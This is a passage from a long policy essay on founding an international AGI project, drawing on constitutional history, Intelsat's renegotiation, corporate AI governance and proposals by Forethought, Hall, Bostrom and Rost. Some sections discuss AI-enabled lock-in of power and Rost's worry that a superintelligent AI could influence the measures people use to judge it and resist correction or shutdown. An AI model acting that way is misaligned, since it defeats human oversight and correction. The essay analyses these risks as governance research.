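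The 64 per cent is probably an average weighted by population. India has about two fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so it would supply about 35 of the 64 points, and the average without it would be about 50 per cent. Weighted and unweighted averages are both valid, but only the weighted one makes the world look mostly favourable to authoritarian rule.

Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports that the same people also like democracy, with majorities in all 24 countries, and a median of 77 per cent, calling rule by elected representatives a good system. The survey left out China and Russia, the members of a global body that would worry the United States most. It also asked citizens about their own country's government, but governments would cast the votes in such a body.

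Legitimacy is the strongest argument for a global body. The nine founders have about 9 per cent of the world's people, and Forethought itself calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the rest. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect AI built mainly in rich countries to harm poorer ones disproportionately, especially those with weak state institutions. Without a global body, those countries would again live under a bargain they had not made.

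Excluding countries could also endanger members. Besides attacking the project, outsiders might cut corners on safety to catch up with it, as Forethought warns. It proposes inviting China to join later to reduce this danger. Including China from the start would reduce it further, but rivals in such a body could block one another's proposals, as they do in the Security Council. A compromise would give outsiders a veto only over changes to their own benefits and the sovereignty promise. The United States might accept that more readily than giving them votes on how to build AGI.

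### When a question can safely wait

Founders may be tempted to postpone some items on the agenda of MacAskill's AI convention, above all the rights of digital minds, resources in space and the control of automated armies. Forethought favours some delay, for example by restricting claims in space. It also wants one convention to handle all the subjects together, since the answers affect one another. That would also let delegates trade concessions across subjects. The deal over the slave trade and the navigation acts shows the danger of such trades, because delegates gave away the interests of people who were absent.

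The cases above suggest that founders can leave a question open if the parties who will settle it later are likely to have about the same power over the outcome as they have now. If the delay itself would strengthen one party, founders should settle the question now or adopt an interim rule that prevents the shift. Since both sides misjudged the future in 1787, founders should ask whether power could shift, not only whether they expect it to.

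| Question | What delay does to power | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Farm prices, 1957 | Little, since each side still needs the other's market | Yes |
| Claims to Antarctica, 1959 | Nothing, since the treaty stops new activity from strengthening a claim | Yes |
| Slavery in the western territories, 1787 | Gives senators to the side that settles more land | No |
| Rights of digital minds | Enriches whoever owns the most of them | Only with interim limits |
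| Resources in space | Rewards whoever gets there first | Only with a freeze on claims |
| Control of automated armies | Ends the government's need for willing soldiers | No |

The Antarctic Treaty is the best model for space. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, some of them overlapping, and the treaty froze every claim. Nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can support its claim. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from claiming territory in space but does not clearly establish who owns what they extract. A freeze in space would have to cover extraction as well, and governments would find it harder to keep once the resources offered large profits, which Antarctica never has.

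Nobody knows whether digital minds will have interests that matter, which is a good reason not to settle their rights permanently now. The three-fifths clause suggests an interim rule that no country or company should gain votes or equity from the digital minds it owns. Founders could also limit how many such minds anyone may create, because owners who had built an economy on them would fight hard against giving them rights. The test shows whether the parties at the table can still reach a settlement later, but not how the delay harms those who are absent. The 20-year wait over the slave trade passes the test, but it was a disaster for the 40,000 enslaved people who landed at Charleston.

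Control of automated armies is the clearest case of a dispute that founders can't safely leave unsettled. Soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, and rulers have to allow for that. Once machines replace the soldiers, a parliament that wants to control the army will have to negotiate with the person who commands it. Founders would need to decide who can give and countermand the machines' orders before any member deploys the machines in large numbers.

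## Amendment, temporary terms and lock-in

Founders who leave a question open need a way to return to it. They can include a procedure for amending the text, or give it an end date and require everyone to renegotiate. If they do neither, later governments usually change the rules by breaking them.

### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to list every national constitution adopted between 1789 and 2006, and found 792. Of these, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended and 192 were still in force. The study counted a change as an amendment if it followed the existing constitution's amendment procedure, and as a replacement if it did not. By this test, the US Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation rather than amending them.

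They then used survival analysis, a method common in medical research, to compare the number of constitutions that ended at each age with the number that had reached it. Constitutions still in force in 2006 count as survivors up to their age that year and then drop out of the calculation, because nobody knows when they will end. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival up to a given age gives the share of constitutions that reach it.

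Half of all constitutions had ended by age 18, and 19 per cent reached 50. The book that followed, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median of 19 years. (The publisher's description of the 2009 edition gives nine, evidently a misprint.) People also quote a mean of 17 years, which looks too low. If half of constitutions outlive 18 and a fifth outlive 50, the mean should be well over 20. The lower figure may be an average of each constitution's age so far, which would understate the lifespans of those still in force.

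Crises shorten these lives. A coup roughly doubled the risk that a constitution would end, and defeat in war raised it by about half. Three features of design went with longer lives:

- **Inclusion.** A text that many groups helped to make should have more defenders. The evidence for this is thin, because the 2007 study had no direct measure of who took part in drafting. Ratification by voters or an elected convention went with longer life in democracies but not in dictatorships.
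- **Flexibility.** A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of reaching 50, against 13 per cent for one that was hard to amend. (Easy and hard here mean one standard deviation either side of the average.) Courts with the power to interpret the constitution also lowered the risk.
- **Specificity.** The researchers expected long, detailed texts to end sooner, because detail ties rulers' hands. Longer texts lasted somewhat longer instead, perhaps because detail makes a breach easier to recognise.

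A flexible constitution can last because it gives way to whoever is strongest. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Argentina, Brazil and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run for re-election. Their constitutions survived, but without the previous limits on re-election. A treaty meant to restrain the leader in AI would serve its purpose poorly if it survived this way.

The US Constitution has lasted much longer than the model in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009) predicts. It is short and hard to amend, and its drafters excluded most of the population, all of which the model associates with an early end. Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, who was still smoking at 117 and lived to 122. Judges supplied some of the missing flexibility by reading old clauses in new ways. Luck may also have helped, so designers who copy the text cannot count on the same durability.

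### Jefferson and Madison on expiry

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison from Paris that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living and the dead have no rights over it. He had used French mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. To enforce a constitution or law for longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

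Jefferson argued that an expiry date protects each generation better than the power to repeal laws it dislikes, because factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and people who benefit from an old law can block its repeal. An amendment rule favours those who like the present terms, since nothing changes unless they agree, while an expiry date favours those who would do well if the terms lapsed.

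Madison replied in February 1790 that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that there might be no government at all if people failed to agree in time. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, because nobody could be sure which rights would survive it. He also thought the living owe something to the dead. A debt that pays for independence or for improvements to the land benefits people not yet born, who can fairly help to repay it. He thought people tacitly consent to a law by leaving it in place.

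Jefferson's figure of 19 years matches the median lifespan of constitutions, and Elkins and colleagues call it "uncannily prescient" in their *Conclusion*. But few of those constitutions ended in the orderly review he wanted. The 2007 study lists France among the few stable democracies that have occasionally replaced their constitutions. Otherwise, frequent replacement accompanied unstable government or dictatorship, though instability probably caused much of the replacement.

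### Rules for changing the rules

None of the main founders adopted Jefferson's idea, though the coal and steel treaty of 1951 came close.

| Founding text | Who must agree to a change | Record |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Normally two thirds of each house of Congress, then three quarters of the states | 27 amendments, the last in 1992 |
| UN Charter | Two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | A few amendments, all between 1963 and 1973 |
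| European treaties | Every member state | Five major revisions between 1986 and 2007 |
| Coal and steel treaty | Every member state | Expired in 2002, after 50 years |

Article V of the US Constitution also protects the small states. On 15 September 1787, two days before the signing, Roger Sherman of Connecticut worried that three quarters of the states might abolish the others or take away their equal vote in the Senate. Gouverneur Morris proposed that no state should lose that vote without its own consent. Madison noted that the "circulating murmurs of the small States" prompted the motion, and nobody opposed it. Some lawyers think one amendment could repeal this protection and a second could then change the Senate, but nobody has tried. Small states can also block most other amendments, since any 13 of the 50 states can do so and the 13 smallest have under 5 per cent of the population.

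At San Francisco in 1945, the small countries accepted the veto partly because the great powers promised them a chance to review it. Under Article 109 of the Charter, if no review conference had met by the General Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the Assembly had to consider calling one. That required only a simple majority of the Assembly and the votes of any seven members of the Security Council, and no permanent member could veto the decision. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold a conference at an appropriate time and appointed a committee to choose the date, but the conference never met. It would have achieved little, because any permanent member could still have blocked its proposals by refusing to ratify them.

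The permanent members accepted one change that most of them had not supported. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. Of the five permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five had ratified the change by 1965. Dozens of newly independent countries wanted the seats, and the change did not alter the veto.

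Larger changes came through practice, without amendment. In 1971 the Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and in 1991 Russia notified the UN by letter that it was taking over the Soviet seat. The Charter still lists "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" as permanent members. This kind of change is quick, but it depends on powerful members accepting it, so it offers little to weak members.

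European governments have revised their treaties more often than their unanimity rule would suggest. They usually changed many things at once, so that each member gained something, and they let reluctant members stay out of parts of the deal. Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, then approved it the next year after Denmark obtained exemptions from the common currency and defence policy. A treaty limiting AI training could not offer exemptions so freely, because one exempt country could undo the limit for everyone.

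The coal and steel treaty expired on 23 July 2002 with hardly any trouble. Its High Authority had merged into the European Commission in 1967, and the general European treaties, which already covered trade in other goods, then applied to coal and steel too. Governments put the remaining money into research on the two industries. The gap Madison feared did not occur because a working replacement existed long before the treaty expired.

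### The Intelsat renegotiation

The Intelsat agreement of 1964 gave the United States most of the votes and made its company COMSAT the manager, but only on interim terms. Forethought describes the promise of new terms as largely a concession to the Europeans. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans thought they could get better terms later, and the Americans wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

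The 1964 text, in the UK Treaty Series, required the governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and to represent "all shades of opinion" in its report. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and members would aim to have new terms in force by 1 January 1970. The new terms had to protect existing investments and give every party a chance to help set general policy. But the old terms would continue until new ones replaced them, so delay helped the United States.

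The first conference opened in Washington in February 1969. According to Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Leonard Marks, the first head of the American delegation, expected one meeting to be enough. The talks took 27 months, and Washburn led the delegation from the end of 1969 and also became chairman of the whole conference. The Americans came well prepared, and their drafts of the main agreement and the operating agreement are in the collection *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*.

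By the time the talks opened, Intelsat had grown from 11 countries to 69, most of which wanted an international organisation instead of one that COMSAT ran. A preparatory committee met three times in 1969 to reduce the number of rival proposals. A second conference in early 1970 also failed to finish, but Japan and Australia put forward a package of compromises, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. The final conference began in April 1971 and approved the text in May, with 73 of the 79 members voting in favour, none against and four abstaining. Nixon congratulated the delegates on the result in *Remarks to the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium Plenipotentiary Conference*.

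Three disputes took most of the time.

**Management.** COMSAT had run the system from the start and wanted to continue. Other countries wanted Intelsat's own staff to take over quickly. The two sides agreed that COMSAT would stay under contract for six more years, until 1979. After that, Intelsat's director general would hire outside firms for technical work where practicable. Washburn remembered this as a promise of further work for COMSAT, but the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) allowed firms of any nationality.

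The United States wanted a single global system, while the Europeans wanted the right to launch their own regional satellites. Under the compromise, a country planning a separate system had to consult Intelsat, whose members would judge whether the system would do the organisation significant economic harm but could only make recommendations. In 1985 the American regulator approved private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if the other members objected.

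COMSAT had over half of the votes when the talks began. Under the new terms, no member could cast more than 40 per cent, whatever its share of the traffic, and the other governors shared any excess equally. The board would try to decide unanimously. Failing that, a decision needed either four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors regardless of their votes. With 40 per cent, the United States could block a decision by the first route. To block one by the second, it needed three other governors on its side, so it could no longer veto a decision alone.

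The board was to have about 20 governors, plus up to five more for groups of countries too small to qualify for a seat. An Assembly of Parties, in which each country had one vote, considered general policy. The new agreement also specified who decides whether a question is procedural, which the UN Charter had left open. The board's chairman decided, and two thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule the decision.

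The new terms took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. Washburn said COMSAT accepted them partly because other countries' traffic was growing faster than America's, so COMSAT's share would fall anyway. He thought most of its managers saw the change as inevitable, though its chairman, James McCormick, seemed to take it as a personal defeat. Intelsat had also cost little for a great power to build. The 1964 agreement put the cost at $200 million, so losing control did not threaten American security.

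The other members had leverage that did not depend on technology. A satellite is useless without ground stations, and every country controlled the stations on its own soil. The use of radio frequencies also required international agreement, and each government had one vote. Even with a growing lead, the United States would have needed these countries to keep its network global.

### Temporary terms for a possible world government

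Forethought's proposed Intelsat for AGI copies the interim clause. Its draft treaty would require definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The clause has a more ambitious purpose than it did in 1964, because Forethought thinks the first AGI project might turn into a world government.

The argument assumes that the project's researchers can make AI do what they intend. Somebody must then decide what principles to give the AI, how to settle cases where they are unclear, and when to change them. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If the AI improves fast enough that nobody else can catch up, the board would control a system powerful enough to dominate every other country.

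Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could monitor it and take it over, while a government has no such superior. Since nobody knows how to design a good world government, Forethought proposes that the first rules lapse after a fixed time, by which point people will have thought longer about the problem and will have advanced AI to help them.

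Each step of the argument could be wrong. Rivals might catch up within months, or new inventions might take years to develop and manufacture, and the project would then be powerful without being a government. Forethought claims only that the evidence does not rule out an intelligence explosion that is very fast, long and concentrated. That is a reasonable basis for a precaution if its drawbacks are small. A temporary treaty does have a drawback, since investors may hesitate to pay for data centres if they cannot tell who will control them in five years. Intelsat's founders addressed this worry by promising to safeguard investments whatever the permanent terms were.

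The larger worry is lock-in, a state in which present rules or power relations become practically impossible to change. Over the past two centuries, half of constitutions have ended within 19 years, which makes lock-in seem unlikely, but advanced AI might remove the causes of those endings. Coups depend on soldiers, revolts depend on soldiers hesitating to shoot, and rulers die and are replaced by successors who want other things. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve an institution's values for millions of years. Computers can store a detailed record of those values with almost no errors, and AI systems could go on applying it long after the people who wrote it had died. An institution that faced no serious rival could then prevent most of the events that usually end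 a regime.

Replacing a text does not necessarily prevent lock-in. Elkins and colleagues count 29 constitutions in the Dominican Republic since 1844, more than in any other country. The government was authoritarian under nearly all of them. An AGI project could likewise negotiate new definitive terms on time and still leave the same people in charge.

### Why the leader might offer less the second time

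The United States gave up control of Intelsat while its lead was shrinking, but a country that led in AI might be far stronger five years after signing an agreement. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its dominance is growing.

Suppose a joint project is worth 100 to its members. In each negotiation, each side receives what it could get without a deal, plus half of the remainder.

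| When they negotiate | US without a deal | Allies without a deal | US share of the deal | Allies' share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 50 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Later, if the US lead has shrunk | 35 | 25 | 55 | 45 |
| Later, if the US lead has grown | 90 | 0 | 95 | 5 |

A promise to renegotiate therefore most benefits whichever party expects to be stronger when talks reopen. In 1964 the Europeans asked for one and the Americans reluctantly agreed. In an AGI treaty the positions could reverse, and the United States might gladly sign an interim clause that its allies should fear. If the allies expected the American lead to grow, they would do better to secure good permanent terms at the start.

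Five years would also be a long time during an intelligence explosion. If the economy doubled every year, as in one of Forethought's examples, it would be 32 times larger when the permanent terms were due. The interim board would already have made the important choices. This happened on a small scale with Intelsat. The United States used its early control to choose satellites in high, fixed positions over the Earth, which suited its aim of reaching poor countries. The renegotiation in 1971 changed who ran the system but not its basic design.

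### What could make an expiry clause hold

Forethought's draft does not settle what happens if the date passes without a new agreement. When Intelsat's members reached that point, they kept the old terms, which benefited the party that preferred them. If an AGI treaty lapsed instead, the ban on outside training and the security rules would end with it, and the strongest member would be free to act alone. Neither outcome would push a leading member to negotiate.

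A better default would separate duties from privileges. On the expiry date, the limits on training and the protection of model weights would continue, but the leader's extra votes would end, and the project could not train or deploy a new model until members agreed new terms. The leader would therefore have to offer the other members something to restart the project. Suppose that, despite a large American lead, failure to agree would leave the United States with 40 and the allies with 20. By the same arithmetic, they would settle on 60 and 40 instead of 95 and 5.

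The default works only if the leader cannot ignore it, which is another form of the commitment problem. A written date could not stop a government that held the data centres and the weights. Chips that stop working unless several founders renew their permission would physically enforce the date, provided the founders installed them before the lead became overwhelming.

The five years should also start earlier. AI could automate AI research well before it could do essentially all economically useful work, as Forethought's definition of AGI requires. The draft leaves doubtful cases to an expert committee but does not list that decision, or the choice of experts, among the major decisions that need two thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore use its ordinary majority to settle the matter and delay the start of the five years, though not past 2045. A treaty could use an earlier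 trigger, such as AI doing most of the project's own research, and require founders to renew the terms every year after that. The allies would then negotiate several times while they still had some leverage, instead of once when they might have none.

Founders could also write the later terms into the first treaty. For example, the American share of votes could fall to 40 per cent on a fixed date, without another conference. The United States would then have to break a rule to keep its larger share, whereas under a renegotiation clause it could simply refuse to agree to a change. But a strong member can still resist a scheduled change, as France did in 1965 when its boycott stopped the European Community's planned move to majority voting.

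Weaker members may also give up an expiry date that they could have used to bargain. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which a conference had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Countries without nuclear weapons could have insisted on short extensions and tied each one to disarmament. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, in return for promises that included a test-ban treaty, which is still not in force. Most of them did not want to risk a world without the treaty, so their threat to let it lapse was weak. Allies in an AGI project would have the same difficulty if they depended on its models.

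Presidential term limits are the most often tested expiry clauses. Getúlio Vargas of Brazil, whose constitution would have barred him from re-election in 1938, abolished it in 1937. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela replaced their countries' constitutions in the 1990s. Mexico has kept its limit of one presidential term almost without interruption since 1917. Congress relaxed the rule in 1927 for a former president, Álvaro Obregón, but he was assassinated before he could return to office, and Congress restored the limit in 1933. Elkins and colleagues attribute the limit's survival to the constitution's great legitimacy. A single-term limit is also simple, so violations are easy to see. Ambitious politicians also have a strong interest in the incumbent leaving on time.

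An AGI treaty could use the same kind of rule, with a public date and no exceptions for emergencies. It would also need people inside the leading country who wanted the date kept, such as a legislature that had to approve the project's money each year, or rival politicians who expected to gain from new terms. These people would have to be able to stop the project without its cooperation. If the project's AI already ran the army and the public finances, they could see a breach as clearly as Mexicans would but be unable to stop it.

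## Limits of the comparison: companies, capability gaps and few cases

States made the bargains of 1787, 1945 and 1951. Each state already governed a population and could promise on its behalf to obey common rules. But private companies build most frontier AI, and some have written their own rules.

### Constitutions that companies write

A week after Anthropic published its document on Claude's values in January 2026, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall wrote in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that it was thoughtful but not a constitution. He compared Anthropic to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who tolerated religious dissent, opposed torture and wrote philosophy, but nothing bound the kings who followed him to do the same.

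Hall takes three tests from the history of constitutions. Power must be divided, so that people with reason to object to an abuse can stop it. The limits on power must be self-enforcing in North and Weingast's sense, meaning that the powerful lose by breaking them. And the arrangement must outlast the people who made it. Hall argues that Anthropic's document meets none of these tests, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at will. Anthropic does instruct Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, but it could remove that instruction by retraining the model.

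Lepore quotes the law professor Aziz Huq on the harm done by the word "constitution". In the passage, which is also in University of Chicago Law School's *Aziz Huq explores issues of AI alignment*, Huq likens Anthropic's "constitution" to Meta's "oversight". Both words suggest that the public can make a company respond, and the companies use them where it cannot. Huq allows that the companies may be sincere, but thinks they are "benefitting from the confusion that results".

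Hall wants a constitution for Anthropic itself instead of its product. As a first step, Anthropic would sign a contract with an outside board of five to seven people, who would see its safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees. Anthropic could not, on its own, dismiss the board or rewrite the contract. If Anthropic feared losing ground to rivals, it could promise to accept the board once OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted something equivalent.

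Hall's example of enforcement by contract is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what users may post. Hall has advised Meta, and Huq finds the company's talk of "oversight" misleading. The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its advice on policy does not. Hall's 90-day delay applies only to release, so a company could still use an unreleased model for AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin. A board meant to prevent a dictatorship would need some power over training and internal use.

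### How company checks have worked

In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, which on paper was a strong check on the company. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and within days Altman was chief executive again. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety, so the episode did not show whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model.

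Sam Altman's dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive showed that the board's legal power was not self-enforcing. Parliament could restrain the English Crown because the Crown needed Parliament's money. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but the investors had the money, the staff could take their skills elsewhere, and both groups wanted him back.

OpenAI has since rebuilt the check. Since October 2025 the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has had the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. A memorandum with California's attorney general lets the foundation's safety committee halt a release, even of a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The memorandum involves a public official whom OpenAI cannot dismiss, which is close to what Hall asked for. But Altman or a deputy still decides for the company whether a model is safe to release,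 and many directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well such a company is governed, because it has to publish so little.

Anthropic divided power more elaborately before it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. The seven founders hold special stock with 50.1 per cent of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

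凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, reports that a majority of the founders directs this whole block of votes. Other shareholders therefore have no more power in those votes than Luxembourg had in 1958, unless the founders fail to agree. In that case, the founders' votes are split in the same proportion as everyone else's.

According to the same article, when the trust chooses one designated director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of employees. Anthropic's president, a founder, sits on the committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders elect three of the seven directors, so one more whom the employees prefer would complete a majority. Mowshowitz (2026) therefore concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders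 and employees together can overrule the trust.

Employees defeated OpenAI's board, and Anthropic has in effect given its own employees a formal vote. This makes its rules sturdier, because the people who could walk out now have a say. It may not make the rules better at restraining the company, because many employees own shares and would lose money if a safety dispute delayed a release.

Anthropic does better on permanence than Hall's comparison with Frederick suggests. Once most founders and their special stock have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, and the trust will still elect a majority of them. But trustees choose their own successors, and loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, on the forum LessWrong, that the agreement governing the trust was still secret a month before the listing. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing the trustees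 was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had also seen nothing that obliges managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

The hardest test of a company's rules so far came in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) points out that the document on Claude's values played no part, because it covers general-access models and not the ones Anthropic supplies to the military. Anthropic relied on its contract instead. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. By several accounts, American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran because they could not quickly remove it from their classified systems.

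Abiri concludes that only public institutions can decide such questions legitimately. But the Department of Defense, which wanted fewer limits, is also a public institution. The dispute better supports rules that bind both companies and governments, such as an act of Congress or a treaty.

American law may also restrict what those rules can cover. McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the First Amendment protects much of an AI constitution as the company's own speech. On this view, Congress could regulate conduct and make companies publish their constitutions, but it could seldom dictate the values in them. If courts agree, an authority that regulated training runs and releases would be easier to defend in court than one that edited companies' principles.

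A founding can create an institution with power over AI even if private companies own the technology. Private firms made most of Western Europe's steel in 1952, and the High Authority could still fine them. The British Parliament put even the East India Company, which governed much of India with its own army, under a government board in 1784 and ended its rule in 1858. The second step took 74 more years and a large rebellion, which is a bad sign if AI moves fast. Private ownership weakens the comparison with Philadelphia more than the one with the Schuman Plan, because the American states were handing over powers they already used, while most governments have barely begun to regulate frontier AI.

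### Shares instead of votes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving AI with companies and letting the world buy into them. It imagines a listed American company, "AGI Corp", whose shareholders include private citizens, sovereign wealth funds and rival governments. Any one country might own up to, say, 20 per cent. The United States could still block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell. Putting data centres in several countries would help enforce the promise to some extent, since other governments could seize the ones on their soil if the United States broke it.

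Bostrom's main reason is that property law, unlike any new AI authority, already exists and has survived a great deal of strain. Rich and powerful shareholders would defend it out of self-interest. Governments could also start at once, whereas a treaty might take years. A laboratory that recruited from nearly 200 countries would also struggle to keep secrets.

Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people. He puts the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), at about 0.96 for an American project and 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. The gap is small, and it concerns share ownership rather than control. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each and class C shares have 1,000. If one share in a thousand were class C and the rest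 class A, the class C holders would have a majority, with 1,000 of every 1,999 votes.

Anthropic's listing shows how this can turn out. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. Buyers got a share of the profits and almost no say in the company's decisions. Bostrom would also like independent charities to own a good part of the company. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, and more as the company's value grows, but it owns the fund outright.

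Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government keeping its promises. When Washington cut allies off from Fable 5, as Leicht describes it, an investor abroad would have kept any claim on the profits but lost access to the model like everyone else. Bostrom concedes that rivals would probably go on building their own AI, and he defends the share-ownership model only against feasible alternatives. He also expects that rapid progress would require officials inside the company or a standing oversight board. The board's founders would face most of the questions about votes and powers that share ownership was supposed to avoid.

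### Governing something more capable than its governors

Madison expected officials to check one another because they would have roughly comparable abilities. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that nearly all theories of government assume comparable abilities, both among rulers and between rulers and ruled. Rost proposes six conditions that any authority should meet and applies them to existing institutions, then to an imaginary superintelligent AI with authority over one field, such as checking compliance with a treaty. People could override this AI and would have to renew its authority periodically. Rost assumes that the AI tries to do its job.

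| Condition | Question | Existing case | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | A secret risk-scoring program in Wisconsin's criminal courts | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can the governed contest and control it? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design may help |
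| Resilience | Can everything else carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design may help |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who served six months at most | Depends on technical progress |

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people lack the tools to see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw every step. Researchers may build the missing tools, but Rost expects a superintelligent AI to reason in ways people cannot follow, because an AI limited to thoughts they can follow would lose its advantage. People could still judge the AI by its results, as they judge central banks, but it might understand the measures of success better than they did and learn to influence those measures.

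The most useful finding is that checks can fail together when they depend on a single ability. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its governors. But people would need the same ability to understand a superintelligent AI's reasons, judge its performance and contest its decisions, and they would lack it.

Institutions may still be able to secure legitimacy and non-domination, because people can often check answers they could not have found themselves. Someone who could never have discovered a proof, for example, can often check it line by line. A constitution could require the AI to give reasons that people can check in this way, or else leave the decision to people. This would not work for forecasts or for choices between values, but it would allow some legitimate authority.

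Rost's verdict on non-domination also conflicts with the verdict on corrigibility. Domination, in the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense, is an uncontrolled power to interfere in other people's lives. If research solved corrigibility, people could shut the AI down without matching its abilities, so its power would no longer be uncontrolled. Rost could answer that people might not know when to shut it down. That is a serious problem, but inspectors, rival AI systems and fixed terms can reduce it.

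Rost anticipates the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail conditions taken from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get varied results on them. This shows that the conditions can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any very capable AI could meet them. Rost also treats failing one condition as disqualifying, while admitting that real institutions do not fully meet all six.

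Most institutions now proposed would have humans govern AI rather than the reverse, so Rost's result does not apply to them directly, but the finding about linked failures does. If all nine founders of an AGI project took advice from the project's own model, their separate votes and vetoes would offer less protection than they appeared to. Founders could reduce this risk by consulting systems from different developers, though models trained on similar data may share the same flaws.

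Unequal understanding has spoiled agreements between people too. In 1840 more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. In the English text they gave up sovereignty, but in the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, they gave up something closer to governorship and kept their chieftainship. New Zealanders still argue over the difference. A government that accepted a text written by another country's AI could misunderstand the consequences as badly, even if the text were in the government's own language.

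### Unions that failed

People tend to study constitutions that lasted. If a type of union survives only half the time, anyone who looks only at survivors will see it succeed every time. The League, the Baruch Plan and four unions from the 1950s and 1960s correct this bias somewhat. Even four successes picked at random would prove little, since a method that works 47 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding four times in a row.

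| Union | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa (the two Rhodesias and Nyasaland) | 1953–1963 | Britain dissolved it after years of African opposition |
| Egypt with Syria | 1958–1961 | Syrian officers staged a coup and left |
| West Indies (ten British territories) | 1958–1962 | Jamaica voted to leave, and Trinidad followed |
| Malaysia with Singapore | 1963–1965 | Singapore separated, and the other members stayed together |

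Jamaica had about half of the West Indies Federation's people but only 17 of the 45 seats in its lower house. The federal government could not levy an income tax for its first five years and depended largely on contributions from the islands. Britain had presented the federation as the route to independence, then accepted that Jamaica could become independent alone. In September 1961, 54 per cent of Jamaican voters chose to leave. Trinidad's premier, Eric Williams, said that nothing was left of the ten-member federation without Jamaica, and he took his country out too.

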